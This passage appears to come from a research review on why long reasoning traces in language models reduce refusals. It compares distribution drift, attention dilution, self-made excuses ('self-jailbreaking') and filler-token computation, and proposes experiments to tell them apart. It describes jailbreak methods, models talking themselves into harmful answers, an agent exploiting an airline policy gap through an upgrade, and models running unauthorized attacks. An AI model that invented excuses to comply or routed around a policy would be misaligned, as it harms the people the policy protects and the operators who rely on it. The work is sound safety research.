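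These results may not carry over to refusals of text requests. An altered image can hide what the model needs to see, but a disguised request usually consists of ordinary words that the model reads easily. Mohammad and Bayazıt's results suggest that models often detect signs of harm but fail to act on them. Prompt drift more plausibly explains failures on text in unusual encodings or rare languages, which a model may misread.

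### How traces leave the training distribution

Trace drift is plausible because developers teach models to reason by training them on long worked solutions, which may include nothing that a model should refuse. For example, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a training set of 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. Their outputs average 2,408 tokens, with a maximum of 25,127. A model trained on this set could learn to write very long traces without ever seeing one that ends in a refusal.

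*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tested the effect of such training by fine-tuning three models on the same mathematics problems and final solutions, with and without long reasoning traces. Attack success rose substantially in all three models after training with the traces, and much less after training without them. Since the mathematics was the same in both cases, something about the traces caused most of the increase. It could be their length or the reasoning habits they teach. The fine-tuned models tended to reason their way to harmful answers, which suggests the habits may matter, and that explanation is closer to loophole search.

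A trace can also be unusual without being long. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made models continue from the first 200 words of another model's trace. A distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters answered 72.2% of StrongReject requests safely on its own, but 35.1% when it continued from traces by the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the least safe model in the family.

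The safety of Qwen3-4B, which was trained differently, fell from 95.2% to 76.7% with the same openings. It fell to 84.4% with openings from the 32-billion-parameter model, though these made the smaller distilled models safer. The second drop might be due to unfamiliar text, or Qwen3-4B may just have followed a worse example, since the larger model is less safe than it is.

Not every unfamiliar trace makes a model less safe. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and in *SafeChain*, distilled R1 models were at their safest with an empty reasoning block, which is about as far from a normal trace as possible. Defenders of trace drift therefore have to specify which departures from training weaken safety, because otherwise their explanation can fit any result.

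Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, looked for drift within single traces. They took responses to WildJailbreak prompts from a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model and a safety-trained version of it, and selected traces that started safely but ended in a harmful answer. GPT-4o then rated each reasoning step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). Ratings often averaged below 1.5 in the first steps and often exceeded 4 in the last ones, but the selection made a rise almost certain. The traces show that a model can start safely and become harmful later, but not that this happens more often in longer traces.

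They found the reverse on harmless requests. In traces that started helpfully but ended in a refusal, helpfulness ratings fell from above 4.5 to below 2 as a small doubt about safety grew into a reason to refuse. If long traces amplify early mistakes of both kinds, longer reasoning should increase both over-refusal and attack success.

### Fading attention and the refusal signal

A long trace might also weaken safety by crowding out the request. Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens, and each attention head (one of many units that do this in parallel) has a fixed total to distribute. The weight it gives to token *i* is

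αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the head's score for that token and the sum covers all the tokens it can attend to. Suppose a request has 50 tokens and every token gets the same score. After a trace of 100 tokens, the request receives 50/150 of the attention, or a third. After 1,000 tokens it receives 50/1,050, or less than 5%.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, call this "attention dilution" and argue that it is unavoidable in models that encode position in the usual way. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who tested token budgets on open models.) The formula alone doesn't show that dilution is unavoidable. In the example, a head could keep a third of its attention on the request after 1,000 tokens by raising each request token's score by ln 10, or about 2.3. Experiments would have to measure whether trained models do this.

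Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, measured a weaker refusal-related activation in an open reasoning model after longer benign reasoning.

Such a measurement typically tracks a single direction in the model's activations, the average difference between refusal and compliance or between harmful and harmless prompts. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed this direction from four open reasoning models, all four complied with more harmful requests, but the method worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Removing it also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. The direction therefore seems to carry information that the models also use for other things, so a weaker signal need not mean an equally large fall in refusals.

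In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, then applied it at every token of the trace. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, stayed about as high as in well-aligned models, and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. This pattern is hard to explain by a gradual loss of attention to the request, which should have made the score start falling much earlier.

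Length still mattered, because cutting the trace short made the final drop smaller and increased refusals. The subject of the trace may partly explain why the two findings differ. A model reasoning about a harmful request keeps mentioning it, which puts the request back among the recent tokens, while long reasoning about something else doesn't mention it.

*RAPO* gives a related account that treats a reasoning trace as a series of ideas, only some of which come with a judgement about safety. Failures are especially likely when the prompt is complex and a long trace contains few such judgements. On this view, the share of the trace that concerns safety matters more than its length.

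### Restating the request or retraining the model

If refusals drop because attention to the request fades, copying the request to the end of the trace should restore them, since its tokens are recent again. If the model never learned to refuse after long traces because its training lacked them, the copy should help little, since the trace is still long and unfamiliar. In that case, safety training on long traces should help.

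| | Safety training on long traces restores refusals | Safety training on long traces changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Restating the request restores refusals** | Fading attention, possibly along with a lack of coverage | Fading attention |
| **Restating the request changes little** | Lack of coverage | Neither, at least for these prompts |

The top-left cell is ambiguous because training on long traces may also teach a model to keep attending to a distant request. Restating the request is therefore the more informative of the two repairs. The experimenter should copy the request word for word, including any disguise, because a plainer version would reveal its purpose, and any improvement could then come from intent inference. The experiment also needs a control with unrelated text of the same length in the same place, and a set of harmless prompts to check for over-refusal.

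Restating instructions has improved compliance with constraints unrelated to safety. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), models solved mathematics problems under extra constraints from the user, and obeyed those constraints less often when their traces were longer. The researchers then prolonged the traces with "Wait" and repeated the constraints, although forcing a model to continue may itself cause drift. Compliance rose, apparently at the expense of correctness. Qwen3-32B obeyed every constraint in 59.3% of its answers, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 17.1% to 21.7% on the constraints and fell from 31.7% to 22.4% on correctness.

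Wu, Xiong and colleagues ran the restate test on 520 harmful requests, disguised using three published methods. They inserted the whole prompt again between the model's reasoning trace and its answer. They also tried a fixed reminder to check whether the response was safe, which did not mention the particular request. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen3-8B.

| Disguise | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, then prompt restated | Reasoning, then safety reminder |
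|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 92.3% | 57.4% | 64.6% | 66.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 76.4% |
| Words drawn in characters | 46.4% | 40.0% | 47.1% | 48.1% |
| Average | 74.7% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 63.6% |

Reasoning lowered the average refusal rate by 17.9 points, and restating the prompt recovered 5.0 points, a little over a quarter of the loss. Restating recovered the whole loss for prompts with words drawn as ASCII art, but almost none of it for prompts with persuasive wording. Fading attention to the prompt therefore seems to explain at most a modest part of the average loss.

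Even that part is uncertain, because the safety reminder did not repeat the request and still worked slightly better. A third insertion, which combined a short summary of the request with an instruction to refuse if it was harmful, raised the average only to 60.8%. That is less than either of the others, which is odd if the summary and the instruction both help. The test had no control with unrelated text, and all the requests were harmful, so the model may have become more cautious in general.

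Wu, Xiong and colleagues address the worry about caution with a test on mathematics problems that contained distracting text. Restating the problem raised accuracy by about 3 points, while the safety reminder lowered it by about 0.4. If they ran each of the 30 problems eight times, as their description suggests, the 0.4-point drop is one answer in 240. These results support the idea that restating helps a model return to its task, but they don't show that the same thing happened on the harmful requests, where a reminder worked just as well.

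The closest published experiments on retraining use flawed traces rather than long ones. Peng and colleagues trained two distilled R1 models with reinforcement learning, starting some traces on harmful requests with unsafe reasoning and some on harmless requests with reasoning that leaned towards refusal. The models had to recover from these bad starts to earn a high reward. Compared with standard reinforcement learning on the same data, this method raised average scores by 12.3% for safety on plainly harmful requests, 21.0% for safety on jailbreaks and 7.8% for helpfulness on prompts that test over-refusal.

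The gains in jailbreak resistance appeared without any planted reasoning at test time, and general caution can't easily explain why both safety and helpfulness improved. Zhu and colleagues also report fewer successful attacks and less over-refusal after fine-tuning models on 1,000 traces that go wrong and then correct themselves. Training can evidently repair how a model responds to bad reasoning. However, neither study varied the length of the traces in safety training to test whether their length caused the problem.

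*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* gives some reason to doubt that a lack of coverage is the main problem. Yin and colleagues selected training examples with the largest final drop in refusal score, and matched the safety gains of the full training set with 1.7% of its data. If the models had never learned how to refuse after reasoning, they would presumably have needed more. It seems more likely that they could already recognise the harm, and that the training helped them act on it when they started the answer.

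To test coverage directly, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests and refusals, one with short traces and the other with traces of up to 2,000 tokens, then measure how often each refuses at trace lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. If coverage matters, the second copy should refuse reliably up to about 2,000 tokens and less often beyond that, while the first should start refusing less often at a much shorter length. If attention to the request is fading, refusal rates should show no particular change at 2,000 tokens, and restating the request should help more as the trace gets longer.

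## Loophole search: reasoning towards permission

If models often recognise harm and help anyway, the loophole search explanation is that they find an argument for allowing the request. Suppose, for illustration, that each sentence of reasoning has a 1% chance of containing an argument the model would accept. A trace of 50 sentences then has a 39% chance of containing at least one, and a trace of 200 sentences has an 87% chance. Attack success should therefore rise with reasoning length, and rise fastest where such arguments are easy to find.

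The word "loophole" covers two problems. The first is a *gap* in the written policy, which an attacker can exploit by wording a request to fit it. The model may then apply the policy correctly and still give an answer the policy was meant to prevent, so the policy needs to be improved. The second is an *excuse*, which is a fault in the model's reasoning. The policy is clear, but the model makes up a reason to comply, for instance by assuming that someone who asks how to steal card numbers must be testing a shop's security.

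### Gaps in the written policy

Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning protected the o1 models on most tasks with clear rules, but they saw little sign of a benefit on "misuse prompts". In these tests, an attacking language model could freely rewrite a harmful question from StrongReject. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the o1 models reasoned.

One question asked how to hide a suicide plan from crisis helplines and keep the related online searches private. The attacker turned this into a request for an educational comparison of privacy technologies, and a model that refused this new request would be over-refusing. But the grader compared the answer with the original question, so ordinary privacy advice could count as a successful attack.

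Zaremba and colleagues blame this mismatch between the grader and the models' own policies, rather than a failure of robustness. They noticed the same problem when they put the questions into the past tense. Attacks that filled the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording, and extra reasoning didn't seem to help. In one case, the model listed ways people had plagiarised academic work in previous years, such as copying text without attribution. The grader marked this as assistance with wrongdoing, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. Human graders often disagreed about such answers too.

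This leaves open whether reasoning failed at all. The models may have handled the rewritten questions correctly at every effort level, leaving nothing for extra reasoning to improve, or the questions may have fooled them at every level. The grader would record a success for the attacker in either case. To find out which happened, someone would have to grade each answer against the policy the model had learned, treating the rewritten question as the request.

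Other results in the same study suggest that the ambiguity mattered. Robustness improved with more reasoning against the published jailbreaks, which were fixed and so couldn't be reworded until the harmful purpose disappeared. It also improved on a set of unambiguous rules from OpenAI's model specification, even though the attacker could choose its wording as freely as with the misuse prompts. But these rules covered different subjects, so ambiguity may not be the only reason the results differed. And even if the rewritten questions did fool the models, a success rate that stays flat as reasoning grows is weak evidence for loophole search, which predicts that it will rise.

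### Excuses that the model makes up

Two papers from October 2025 describe models whose reasoning produces justifications for complying with harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. After this training, their compliance with StrongReject requests rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95%. Their reasoning traces often contained innocent explanations that nothing in the requests suggested: the user might be a security professional, a novelist or a curious student, or the question might be hypothetical. Other traces included possible benefits or speculation about legal exceptions.

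Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find the sentences containing excuses in each trace. They checked its results against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. Of the traces GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% did contain an excuse, and it flagged 93.0% of all the traces that contained one. Excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of successful attacks, depending on the model.

In more than 85% of the traces with excuses, the model had also recognised that the request was harmful or illegal. That figure is high partly because the instructions to GPT-5 defined an excuse as a sentence from a model that "clearly understands that the request is harmful". In a separate test that avoids this problem, Yong and Bach asked the models whether each request was safe, and the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

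The models don't seem to have copied the excuses from their training data. One of them, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found no phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in those examples.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an even higher figure in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They ran several reasoning models on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and divided each trace into stages of noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. They use "self-jailbreak" for cases where the model notices the risk and later overrides its own judgement. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

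But their self-jailbreak category covers more than excuses. In more than 55% of self-jailbreaks, the model assumed it could give a harmful answer as long as it added a warning, without finding any reason to think the request was innocent. DeepSeek-R1 reinterpreted the request as benign in only 41% of its self-jailbreaks, which is about 38% of all its unsafe answers and well within Yong and Bach's range. Some of those reinterpretations may have come from the attacker, because WildJailbreak prompts often supply a cover story. The plain requests that Yong and Bach used don't supply one.

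### Training models not to act on excuses

Both teams reduced harmful answers by training. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 with 50 added examples of careful reasoning about safety. Mao and colleagues targeted the faulty step with two methods. In one, the model rewrote its risk analysis and choice of response. In the other, it kept the original trace and added a self-check at the end. The table also includes SafeKey, a method by Zhou and colleagues that Mao and colleagues ran for comparison.

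| Model | Added training | Attack success on StrongReject | Attack success on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 50 safety examples | 80.2% → 4.9% | 90.7% → 19.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Rewritten analysis | 12.3% → 1.1% | 35.2% → 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-check at the end | 12.3% → 1.7% | 35.2% → 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | SafeKey | 12.3% → 0.3% | 35.2% → 7.3% |

SafeKey made Qwen3-32B about as safe as the methods that target excuses, even though it doesn't target them. But it lowered the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, from 81.7% to 71.7%, while the model scored 82.1% after training on rewritten analyses. So targeting excuses may preserve more of a model's ability to reason, but its success doesn't show that excuses caused the harmful answers.

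About 37% of the retrained s1.1's *safe* outputs still had an excuse in the trace. The model considered the innocent purpose and refused anyway, so an excuse alone isn't enough to produce a harmful answer. Yong and Bach found that the training had made the model less compliant in general, which may matter more than whether it writes excuses.

However, a result from Mao and colleagues suggests that learning to write bad reasoning does some damage by itself. When they trained Qwen3-8B on traces with a self-check, they normally included the faulty reasoning only as context and did not train the model to write it. When they trained the model to write the faulty reasoning too, attack success on WildJailbreak was 22.4% instead of 8.0%, even though every faulty passage still led to a correction.

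### How much harm excuses can explain

Yong and Bach came closest to isolating the effect of a single excuse. In 102 cases, they paused the model at an excuse and made it regenerate that sentence until it no longer contained one, keeping all the earlier text the same. They then scored the model's activations along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with seeing a request as harmful. An excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed the scores by −0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

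This is good evidence that excuses change the model's internal state. It doesn't show how often the final answer would have changed, which determines attack success. In another test, Yong and Bach added excuses from s1.1 to the harmful prompts, which overcame the safeguards of the original Qwen model and of models from another family. But those excuses came from the user, and a model might reasonably give a user's explanation more weight than its own speculation.

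They also suggest that excuses explain why *SafeChain* found R1 models safer with an empty reasoning block, since a model that doesn't reason can't make excuses. Excuses can be only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues reduced attack success on StrongReject from 70.9% to 3.1% by switching off reasoning in the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. If excuses appear in at most 60% of successful attacks, removing them would still leave attack success at 28% or more, even if every attack that involved an excuse had depended on it. The two studies used different graders and trace lengths, but those differences hardly account for the 25-point gap.

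Sentence-by-sentence labels also suggest that many harmful answers don't need an excuse. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,018 traces containing harmful reasoning from four open models, and a language model gave each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels. The researchers found the first sentence in each trace that worked on the harmful task and looked at the five sentences before it. In 70% of the traces, those five sentences contained no excuse, no other attempt to get around a safeguard, and no sign of caution. An excuse from earlier in the trace could still have had an effect, since the average trace had 56 sentences, but the model rarely seems to argue its way to permission.

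More recent models show the same pattern. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines runs in which Mythos 5 and other models carried out attacks that nobody had authorized. Depending on the model, the traces explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of these runs. In the rest, the model never raised the issue, so it wrote no excuse for the harm. Mythos 5 also made convenient assumptions. For example, it often saw a CLAUDE.md file in a code repository and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, which may have been an excuse or just a hasty inference.

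### Long traces and appeals to education

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) connects excuses to reasoning length. It tested nine models with four kinds of jailbreak and found that attacks nearly always succeeded more often with reasoning on. Among the responses with reasoning, the harmful ones had longer traces. About a third of harmful responses mentioned educational purposes, and about 80% contained wording associated with refusals.

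These are correlations, and they could have other causes. A model that has decided to help will often plan its answer in the trace, so compliance may cause the longer reasoning rather than result from it. Elaborate jailbreaks may both take longer to work through and succeed more often. A longer text is also more likely to contain any given phrase, which is a serious problem here because the list of refusal wording includes "never", "is not" and "I must" as well as "I cannot assist". The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the models knew that they should refuse.

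Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did control for length in *When Thinking Backfires*, but in training. They fine-tuned eight models on solutions to school mathematics problems. One version of the solutions contained what they call effort-minimising reasoning, such as looking for confirmation of a first answer instead of checking it. The other version was about as long but had these habits edited out. All eight models gave more harmful answers after training on the first version, with an average rise of 12.9 percentage points for the four models with a standard architecture. Five of the eight gave fewer harmful answers after training on the edited version.

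Solutions of similar length affected safety quite differently, depending on the habits they taught. A habit of confirming first impressions could plausibly lead a model to justify helping, which would support the loophole search explanation. But the training had nothing to do with permission, and the results don't show what happens when the same model writes a longer trace.

Yan and colleagues also found that four Qwen3 models all gave fewer harmful answers with reasoning off. For Qwen3-32B, the share fell from 23.1% to 7.6%. In Qwen3-4B with reasoning off, they found attention heads that focused on the empty space between the markers for the start and end of reasoning when the model was about to refuse. With reasoning on, an example head attended mainly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Disabling these heads weakened the internal refusal signal more than disabling random heads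 did.

If this is right, switching reasoning off removes the opportunity for excuses, and the empty block itself also helps the model refuse. Qwen3 has an official mode that uses such a block, so it presumably learned this association in training. This would help explain why an empty block improves safety by more than excuses can account for. It also means that comparing reasoning on with reasoning off is a poor test of loophole search.

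### The closed-gap test

A better test keeps reasoning on and changes how much room the rule leaves for argument. The prompt could be the novelist's request for a scene in which a locksmith opens a particular front-door lock. An open rule might forbid "helping people break into homes", which leaves room to argue that a story isn't help. A closed rule would forbid working instructions for opening a household lock in any context, including fiction, teaching and security testing. The experimenter gives the model one of the two rules and uses budget forcing to hold the reasoning trace at 100 tokens in some runs and 1,000 in others.

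If the model uses longer traces to find gaps in the rule, attack success should rise as traces grow from 100 to 1,000 tokens under the open rule but stay about the same under the closed one. If it rises equally under both, gaps in the rule aren't the reason. The model may be making excuses that the rule plainly excludes, or the longer trace may weaken safety in another way, such as through distribution drift.

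Three precautions would make the result easier to interpret:

- The grader should ask whether the answer contains working instructions for the lock, not whether it breaks the rule. Otherwise the standard changes along with the rule, which is close to the problem that Zaremba and colleagues ran into.
- The closed rule is longer and sounds stricter, so it may just make the model more cautious. A third rule could be equally long and strict but leave the gap open.
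- The prompts should include harmless requests that all three rules allow, to measure over-refusal.

Anthropic reported something close to half of this test in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The model played an airline's customer service agent under a policy that banned changes to basic economy bookings. Instead of refusing, it sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one. At other times, it upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight. In one trace, the model described the upgrade as a solution that "would be within policy!" The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic added that the policy was meant to prevent changes by any route.

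That shows that closing a gap can work on a capable closed model, but not that longer reasoning leads a model to find more gaps, because the comparison didn't hold reasoning length fixed. Whether the model did anything wrong is also debatable, since the scoring rules required a refusal but the stated policy allowed each step.

In the closed-gap test, the model may still write excuses that ignore the rule. The experimenter can then remove those sentences, as in the remove-and-supply test. If the model goes back to refusing, the excuses caused it to comply. If it still complies, it may have written the excuses after the outcome was settled. The experimenter may have to remove several sentences, since Yong and Bach marked five excuses in one s1.1 trace about a white supremacist website.

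In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read two ways, and told them to act as a helpful tax agent. They then swapped the two tax rates. A model that looks for loopholes changes its reading to benefit in both versions, while a model that always reads the rule the same way benefits in one and loses in the other. A safety experiment could likewise swap which reading of a rule permits the request. If the model switches readings to reach permission, and does so more often in longer traces, that would be hard to explain as honest confusion about the rule.

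Choi and colleagues' results don't suggest that long reasoning is enough to cause such behaviour. In another of their tasks, a model had instructions to keep as many objects as possible, and a user asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, handed over only one object, although it correctly answered that the user wanted more than one. Distilled R1 models, which reason at length, didn't exploit the loopholes. The goal in the prompt may have influenced them less, or they may have been worse at spotting the ambiguity.

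### One process with two conclusions

Intent inference and loophole search sound like opposites, but both have the model asking what a request is for. "Maybe they want to break in" and "maybe they're writing a novel" can come from the same process. Suppose each sentence has a probability *p* of settling the model on a harmless purpose and a probability *q* of settling it on a harmful one, and the model doesn't reconsider. If it would comply with a share C₀ of requests without settling on either, then after *n* sentences it complies with

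C(n) = C₀sⁿ + [p / (p + q)](1 − sⁿ), where s = 1 − p − q.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *p* is 1% and *q* is 2%. If the model would grant a plainly harmful request 5% of the time without reasoning, it grants it 32% of the time after 100 sentences. If it would grant a well-disguised request 80% of the time without reasoning, it grants it 36% of the time after 100 sentences. The same process makes the model less safe on the first request and safer on the second. Because the formula can fit many different curves, we can't tell which explanation is right from whether the attack success rate rises or falls.

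Testing whether the model's conclusion changes with the evidence would help separate examining a user's likely intent from assigning a benign motive to justify helping. The experimenter could write pairs of requests that differ only in a detail about purpose. In one request, the user has lost the key to their own flat and the letting agent is closed until Monday. In the other, the flat belongs to a neighbour who is away until Monday. Kakkar and colleagues make the same distinction in the *HarmThoughts* labels, which would be useful for reading the traces.

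If longer reasoning helps the model infer intent, it should more often judge the first request harmless and the second harmful. If longer reasoning leads to loophole search, the model should more often judge both harmless, including the one about the neighbour's flat. If longer reasoning only makes the model more cautious, it should more often judge both harmful. The signal-detection measure d′ should rise with reasoning length only if the model gets better at inferring intent.

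Yong and Bach's results on plain requests already suggest that some models search for loopholes. These models' reasoning traces often move from "this is illegal" to "maybe it's for a story" without any new information about the user. Such a guess isn't always a mistake, because an innocent purpose is sometimes more likely. But a model that was weighing the evidence should also move from an innocent explanation to a harmful one when the request gives it reason to, and the paired requests would show whether it does.

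## Computation versus content: do the extra tokens need to say anything?

Intent inference and loophole search both depend on the words in a reasoning trace. If the compute account is right, the words don't matter, and a thousand dots might have the same effect as a thousand tokens of argument. On the content account, the dots should have no effect.

### How an extra token adds computation

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes every token through a fixed stack of layers. DeepSeek V3, for example, has about 60 layers and uses about 37 billion of its parameters on each token, which comes to roughly 74 billion arithmetic operations. It can't do more computation than that on one token, however hard the question is. But at each layer, the model can use what it has computed for earlier tokens. A hundred tokens between the question and the answer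 therefore give the model a hundred more places to work out and store intermediate results.

Tokens that the model writes itself also allow more steps in sequence. Suppose the question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. If the model writes "86", a result from the last layer becomes input to the first layer, and the search for the element can start from there. With L layers and n written tokens, a chain of dependent steps can run through roughly n × L layers. Filler tokens are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. They add parallel computation, but even with 1,000 of them, the longest chain from question to answer is still L layers.

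A filler experiment therefore tests whether width is enough. If a model does as well with dots as with its own words, it didn't need the words. If it does worse, the benefit of reasoning may still come from extra computation, but in depth rather than width. Added depth requires tokens that carry results forward, so their content matters, at least for the model's computation, and the computation and content accounts are compatible.

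### Filler helps recent models answer questions

In earlier studies, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested newer models on maths problems that they had to answer without written reasoning. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Dots, mock Latin and repeating the problem worked about as well.

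Some of the largest gains came on questions with hidden steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested two-step questions, like the one about Tesla, and three-step questions. With the same filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions and from 5% to 7% on three-step ones.

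The Gemini figures are harder to interpret because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt instead started its answer for it and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up may have lowered its scores, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised them. The set-up may also explain why, in the maths study, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8% while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. If the filler prompted the model to reason more often, more of its answers would have counted as wrong.

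Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions when neither model writes any reasoning.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internal activity of large open models at the filler positions. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations, from 31% to 61%, and the intermediate values appeared in its activations along the row of dots. These values emerged in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, which fits a computation that is wider but not deeper.

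The researchers also checked that the model used what it had stored at the filler positions. In a simpler task, the model added a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death. They copied the stored results at those positions from a run with one fact into a run with another. The answer that matched the copied fact rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can do useful computation over meaningless tokens.

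### The kind of filler matters

If only computation mattered, any filler of the same length should help equally. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences, lists of animals and repeated dots. The table shows how counting from 1 to 100 affected some of the models, after ten worked examples that contained the same filler.

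| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic may be a selection effect. When asked to count, the model reasoned in roughly 90% of its outputs despite being told not to. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the ones that remained were probably for easier problems.

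Filler with different content can affect accuracy differently even when it adds the same amount of computation. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler. A hundred tokens of Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while a hundred tokens of animal names reduced it to zero. With the animal names, the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers, so they had apparently changed how it interpreted the task.

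For the smaller Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that hurt most without worked examples helped most with five or ten. A single filler experiment is therefore weak evidence about computation in general. Brauer and colleagues found less variation between dots, numbers and letters, but scrambling the numbers or letters reduced accuracy by about ten points on the single-fact task.

### Filler also changes positions and attention

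Adding filler moves the answer further from the question and gives the model something else to attend to. In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found that attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8% without filler. With filler, attention to the question at the same layer was only 3% to 4%, while 13% to 18% went to the filler. This didn't hurt accuracy, because the filler positions had attended to the question and passed on the information needed for the answer. But if refusal depends on attending directly to the request, the same shift could weaken refusal even as the model does more computation.

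Comparing filler placed before and after the question helps separate these effects. A model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so it can't use filler placed before a question to work on that question. On multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points from filler after the question and 1.6 from the same filler before it. Brauer and colleagues found no gain when the filler came first. In these cases, the model apparently used the extra positions to work on the question.

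Filler can raise accuracy even when the model can't use it to compute anything about the question. Without worked examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. They suggest that the filler may have helped by changing positions or redistributing attention.

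### Filler and refusal

Searches turned up no published test of how filler tokens affect refusal in a reasoning model. The closest result concerns padding, the meaningless tokens that software adds to make prompts in a batch equally long. Models are supposed to ignore padding, but programming errors can expose them to it. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately exposed Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, to padding on 200 harmful prompts. The model mostly refused when there was a little padding, but it complied with 77.5% of the prompts at the largest amount tested.

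The padding came before the request, so the model couldn't have used it to think about the request. Extra computation is therefore a poor explanation, and unfamiliar input, as in distribution drift, is a better one. If filler in a reasoning trace also made a model refuse less, that alone wouldn't refute the compute account, because the effect of unfamiliar input could hide a benefit from the extra computation.

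Even a few tokens with almost no content can change how often a model responds harmfully to unsafe requests. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base model (one without later training as an assistant) continued from different short openings. Changing only the openings' punctuation and spacing moved the rate of harmful responses from 0.2% to 42.4%. A string of dots might likewise resemble a kind of document in which refusals are rare.

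A filler test of refusal needs controls for all this. The experimenter should use several kinds of filler and, in one condition, put the same filler before the request, where it can disturb the model but can't help it examine the request. The experimenter should also check that the model can use filler on a task like the multi-step questions. Otherwise, if filler has no effect on refusal, the reason may be that the model can't use filler at all.

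The scattered requests that Fu and colleagues used are the most promising place to look for an increase in refusals from filler, if there is one, because a model has to find and combine the pieces of each request, much as it combines facts to answer a multi-step question.

### Comparing traces that follow the same plan

Filler always produces a trace that the model wouldn't have written. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found that rewriting a trace in ordinary prose has the same problem. They used a procedure in which one copy of a model proposes tokens and another accepts or rejects them according to its own probabilities. The second copy rejected the first token of all 335 wordy rewrites, even when both copies had the same weights and differed only in their prompts. Any experiment that edits traces, including the remove-and-supply test, may therefore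 be using text the model wouldn't have written, although one rejected token doesn't show how strange the rest of a rewrite is.

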